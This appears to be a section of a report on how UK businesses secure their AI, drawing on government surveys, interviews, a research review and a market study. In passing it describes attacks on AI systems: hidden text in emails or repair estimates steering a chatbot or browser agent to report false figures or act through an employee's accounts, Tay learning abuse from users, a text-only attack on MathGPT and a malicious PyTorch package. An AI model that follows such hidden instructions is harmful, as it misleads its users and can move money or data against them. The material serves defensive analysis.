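The public evidence doesn't show how many AI developers meet the Code's requirements, because most of it concerns companies that buy and use AI. About a quarter of the UK businesses that use AI, or are thinking of using it, say they have security practices for it. When interviewers asked firms to describe such practices, most of the answers described ordinary IT security. There is less evidence about why companies don't do more. Firms have given some reasons, but other common explanations, such as that some defences reduce accuracy, are inferences that the surveys didn't test.

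### What businesses report

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has the largest sample. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 randomly chosen UK businesses by telephone and online, and weighted the answers to match the business population. The survey excluded sole traders and firms with no IT or online presence. Of the businesses surveyed, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it.

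Ipsos asked this combined 31% of businesses whether they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. Only 24% of them did, which is about 7% of all businesses. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

The figure was higher in DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), where 40% of the 239 businesses already using AI had security practices specifically for it. These businesses were among 350 using or planning to use AI that IFF Research interviewed by telephone, in nine sectors including finance, health and manufacturing.

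| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered the question | 239 businesses using AI | Businesses using, adopting or considering AI |
| Weighted to match UK businesses | No | Yes |
| Had security practices for AI | 40% | 24% |
| Did not | 47% | 69%, of whom more than half planned to |

Despite the fall from 40% to 24%, the surveys are consistent with no change in practice, because the two figures describe different groups. The 40% excludes 111 firms in the 2024 survey that were only planning to use AI. If none of them had practices yet, the share among all 350 firms was about 27%, close to the later figure. The 2024 sample also had a higher proportion of medium and large firms than the business population does, and very small firms were less likely to have practices (31%).

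Both figures may be too high. Only 3% of the 10,924 businesses that IFF called took part in 2024, and firms that take security seriously may have been more willing to talk about it. The surveys also rely on unverified answers from the firms themselves.

### What counts as a practice?

IFF asked 150 firms that had or intended to have AI security practices what those practices were or might be. The most common answer, from 27%, was firewalls for AI. Another 19% said they made sure that third parties didn't receive personal data, 7% mentioned logins or passwords, and 2% mentioned staff training. A further 29% didn't know, although interviewers had asked to speak to the person responsible for cyber security.

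A "firewall for AI" could be a classifier that screens prompts, which would help against prompt injection. It could also be an ordinary network firewall, which would let through an email with hidden instructions like any other email. None of the answers DSIT lists clearly describes testing an AI system with adversarial attacks or limiting what it may do. Some firms may do both without mentioning it in a 15-minute interview, but the 40% figure is weak evidence that they do.

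However, a low figure doesn't always mean neglect. Among firms using AI, 38% named ChatGPT, more than any other product. A shop that uses it to edit advertisements has little for an attacker to steal or misdirect, and its ordinary security may well be enough. The surveys don't separate such firms from those whose AI handles payments or medical records, so they can't show how many firms that need AI-specific defences lack them.

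### Inside five firms

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for a 2020 paper on industry attitudes to adversarial machine learning, and found that most lacked the tools to protect their models. The government surveys since then have covered many more firms, but in much less detail.

Grant Thornton did a smaller set of interviews for the 2024 risk assessment it co-wrote for DSIT. It invited 17 organisations and spoke to five client firms and two outside experts. The firms were a bank, a pension fund manager, a national newspaper, a cyber security company, and a group that provides healthcare and insurance. Some firms were unaware of the AI in their operations and the risks it brought, and the rest knew about the risks but lacked the expertise to assess them.

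Only the bank used AI beyond standard products such as Microsoft's Copilot. It had listed AI risks, including poisoning and model inversion, and planned to put minimum security standards in its contracts so that it could take legal action after a breach. But it assumed its existing software would flag a serious data leak from an AI system, and had never tested this. None of the five firms had a plan for responding to an attack on its AI.

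The cyber security company had put off adopting advanced AI until defences had a better track record. The healthcare and insurance group and the fund manager were talking to start-ups that sold AI security, but knew they couldn't judge whether the products worked, so they had asked academics to help.

The interviews covered five clients of one consultancy, too few to show how common these attitudes are, and took place before the Code existed. But the organisations invited had between 1,000 and more than 20,000 employees, and most smaller companies have fewer specialists. If a global bank hadn't tested whether it would notice a leak from its AI, a vendor with 30 staff may not have either.

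### Sellers who know the Code and buyers who don't ask

The best evidence on awareness of the Code comes from companies that sell AI security, not from those that build AI. For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 of the UK's roughly 111 AI security providers between November 2025 and January 2026. When prompted, 92% said they had heard of the Code, and 48% said they knew it in detail. Half referred to the Code or the ETSI standard when they created or sold services.

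These figures are weak evidence about AI developers, because they come from security firms, which have a commercial reason to know the Code. Some of the answers may also overstate awareness. Although 86% of the providers said they were aware of the ETSI standard, EN 304 223, ETSI only published it in December, while the survey was under way. Some respondents were perhaps thinking of the specification from the previous April.

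Around half of the security providers reported limited interest among customers who thought their existing security was enough or underestimated the chance and impact of a breach. When Pye Tait asked AI security providers what would encourage them to offer more, 70% said greater demand from clients and 51% said legislation. The providers would profit from both, so their view of customers isn't neutral, but the buyers' own answers also suggest limited interest. In the 2024 survey, 39% of businesses said they expected no particular security features to be built into AI companies' products, and 33% were unsure.

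In late 2025 only 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% had looked at their wider supply chain. Among large businesses the figures were 48% and 24%. The hypothetical motor insurer would count as large, so on these figures there is about an even chance that it has reviewed its claims vendor and about a one in four chance that it has looked further, for example at the AI company whose language model the vendor rents.

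Many buyers rely on a supplier's reputation instead. When Ipsos asked about buying software, 38% of businesses said security wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business told interviewers that it had adopted a new customer-management system even though the person responsible for security had pointed out that it didn't support multi-factor authentication. A buyer that accepts a product without such a familiar control is unlikely to reject one because nobody has tried adaptive attacks on it.

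The share of large businesses that require suppliers to hold some security standard or accreditation rose from 21% to 41% in a year, and the share that ask for Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, rose from 10% to 26%. Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates, so a vendor could hold it and still sell an assistant that follows instructions hidden in text. But a buyer that already asks for a certificate in its contracts could ask for a test report there too.

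### From the laboratory to the product

Companies can only adopt defences that exist in a usable form. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast, examined how much of the research had reached that stage. The team found about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023 and analysed 415 of them in detail: 323 academic papers, 41 documents from standards bodies, 31 industry reports and 20 government documents.

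Few of the academic papers studied conditions like those a company would face. About 60% assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and 25% assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. Most were about image recognition, where attacks are easy to generate. Researchers tested their defences on public datasets in laboratories, or at best in realistic simulations, and the Belfast team found no study that evaluated a defence in real use.

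It also found no evidence that companies had deployed the academic defences. Researchers usually released their code as a prototype, and the available toolkits required expert knowledge of AI. Most of the free tools from industry help engineers find weaknesses but not fix them. An engineer at the claims vendor could use one to discover that the damage grader is easy to fool, but would then have to work out a remedy from research papers, few of which give practical advice.

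The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that companies don't use these defences, because a company that does has little reason to say so and may prefer that attackers not know. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues acknowledge that public sources may not reflect what industry does. Their finding is also out of date for the largest AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI now run classifiers in their products, train models to resist prompt injection and publish the results. Smaller vendors rarely publish such results, and many still depend on image models or fraud scores that these defences don't protect.

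Research still lags behind products. In October 2026 the NCSC announced a new AI chapter in its research problem book, as the latest models change what both attackers and defenders can do. A company waiting for settled methods, as the cyber security firm was in 2024, may therefore have to wait some time.

### Why don't companies do more?

IFF asked firms that had no AI-specific practices, and didn't intend to have any, why this was, and no single reason dominated. About 14% hadn't considered it or didn't know enough about it, and another 14% said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive. A further 11% said they didn't use AI widely enough to need special measures, and 10% said their general security already covered it. These are the only direct answers from a sizeable sample, and they date from early 2024.

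A shortage of skills is the best supported of the other explanations. The interviewed firms that knew about the risks said they lacked the expertise to assess them. DSIT's *AI cyber security* (2025) responds to requests for help by offering an implementation guide, which is more useful to a company whose engineers don't know where to begin than to one with nobody to do the work. The person looking after cyber security had a specialist IT job in only 3% of businesses with fewer than ten employees, and in many of them that person was the owner or chief executive.

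Cost may deter some businesses from testing, though it isn't among the main reasons that IFF recorded. One small health and social care business told Ipsos that the economy had strained its finances and that it couldn't find £18,000 for new computers. Past losses may also have been too small to make testing look worthwhile. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median reported cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only the worst 5% of cases cost £4,000 or more. A firm judging by this experience would be unlikely to pay two testers for a fortnight. But phishing was the most disruptive attack for 69% of the organisations affected, so these costs are a poor guide to how much a company could lose through an AI agent with access to payments.

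Adversarial training reduces accuracy, which gives a well-informed vendor a good reason to refuse it, and Martinez del Rincon and colleagues report that defences with mathematical guarantees can take several orders of magnitude longer to train. But this trade-off explains inaction only if companies have weighed it, and DSIT doesn't report that any of the five firms tried a defence and abandoned it for this reason. It also doesn't explain why firms neglect easy measures that don't affect accuracy, such as loading only the weights from a model file.

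Dependence on suppliers matters because most firms don't build their own AI. For every type of AI in the 2024 survey, firms most commonly adopted it by buying external software or a ready-to-use system. A company that rents a language model can't retrain it or inspect its weights. Of the firms that bought off-the-shelf products, 31% had AI-specific practices, compared with 63% of those that had outsourced the development of their AI. The second figure comes from only 35 firms, but it makes sense because a company that commissions a product has to discuss its requirements, which can include security. The surveys suggest that many buyers never ask suppliers for information, though suppliers do sometimes withhold it.

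The lack of an agreed measure makes the other problems worse. The healthcare group and the fund manager were willing to consider paying for AI security but couldn't tell a good product from a bad one. A buyer in that position can reasonably delay or choose the cheapest product. This difficulty would help explain why even companies with money and specialist staff had done so little, though no survey has measured how much it matters.

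Finally, managers hear of few attacks. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that almost no company had publicly reported an attack on an AI system in use. In the 2024 survey, 4% of the small group of firms that had outsourced their AI development, or one or two companies, said they had suffered a breach as a result.

There may be few reports of attacks because attacks are rare, or because firms don't notice or disclose them. In the latest survey, only 40% of businesses that identified a breach of any kind reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. A company that doesn't monitor its model may never discover that someone has attacked it. The true number of attacks is therefore probably higher than the reported one, but it isn't clear by how much.

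### Do real attackers use researchers' methods?

Some security specialists think companies are right to pay little attention to academic attacks. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Academic attacks on image models mostly rely on computing gradients, whereas criminals usually look for an easier method.

The known cases support this. Most of the 23 case studies in the risk assessment for DSIT are demonstrations by researchers. At least five involved real attackers, including the man in wigs who got past ID.me's checks and whoever flooded VirusTotal with ransomware variants. None of the five appears to have depended on gradients. The other three cases went as follows:

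- Two people in China hijacked the camera feed to a tax office's face-recognition system, set up a fictitious company and issued false invoices. The fraud brought in $77 million.
- Users of the message board 4chan sent abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. It began to repeat the abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.
- An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular AI library, so that some users installed it by mistake. This would have worked against any software.

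On this view, a company that spends its budget on resisting invisible pixel changes is preparing for the wrong attacker.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, crude attacks are easier to discover, so they may be over-represented among known cases. The man in the wigs left photographs that investigators could look at, but if a damage grader misjudged a subtly edited picture, the insurer would be left with a photograph that looked normal. Second, attacks that no criminal uses can still be worth testing. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues consider even purely academic attacks useful for finding the limits of a system's security.

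Language-model products have weakened the argument further, because an attacker can now do a lot without any mathematics. The attack on MathGPT used only typed text, and a dishonest garage could mislead the insurer's assistant with an email. Where a mathematically computed attack works better, one skilled person can find the wording and publish it for others to paste.

Real attackers may therefore still not compute gradients, but they don't need to with these products. The conclusion that ordinary companies can ignore attacks on models holds only for some products. It is still reasonable for an image model that grades dented bumpers, provided the vendor has dealt with the simple tricks, but not for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can propose payments.

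Attacks now take less effort, but this doesn't prove that they have become common. Testers have measured how easily they can mislead or jailbreak these products, while the business surveys don't measure how often criminals try. A company has to infer that from what an attacker could gain. Fraudulent insurance claims, for example, were profitable long before anyone could automate them.

### AI tools that nobody approved

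Surveys probably miss some AI use, because employees use tools that their company hasn't approved or doesn't know about. Ipsos and IFF each aimed to question the person responsible for cyber security. In late 2025, 45% of businesses said AI wasn't relevant to them, and some of those presumably had staff who pasted work into a chatbot. The interviews for DSIT found organisations that were unaware of AI in their own operations, but none of these studies measured how common unapproved use is. Researchers would have to ask employees, who may not want to admit to it.

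Suppose a busy claims handler pastes a repair estimate into a personal chatbot account and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the estimate could make the chatbot report a false total. The insurer's filters wouldn't screen the text, and its logs wouldn't record the exchange. The customer's details would also leave the insurer's control. The chatbot can't pay anyone, so the handler still has a chance to notice the wrong figure before any payment is made.

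The risk is greater if the handler installs an AI agent in a web browser, because the agent can act through any account the handler has open, which may include the claims system. The hidden text would then reach an agent that has the handler's own access and is not bound by the restrictions on the insurer's official assistant.

If a company bans an AI tool, staff who find it useful may hide their use of it. One charity told Ipsos that it had recently become more open to AI and had chosen a closed tool for its team, so that its data stayed inside the organisation. This seems more likely to work than a ban alone, as long as the approved tool is good enough that staff don't return to the old one. Only 7% of the firms that described their AI security practices in 2024 mentioned policies on how staff may use AI.

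The insurer could also block unapproved browser agents on its own computers and search its network logs for connections to chatbot services. Neither measure would reveal a handler who photographs the screen and uploads the picture from a phone.
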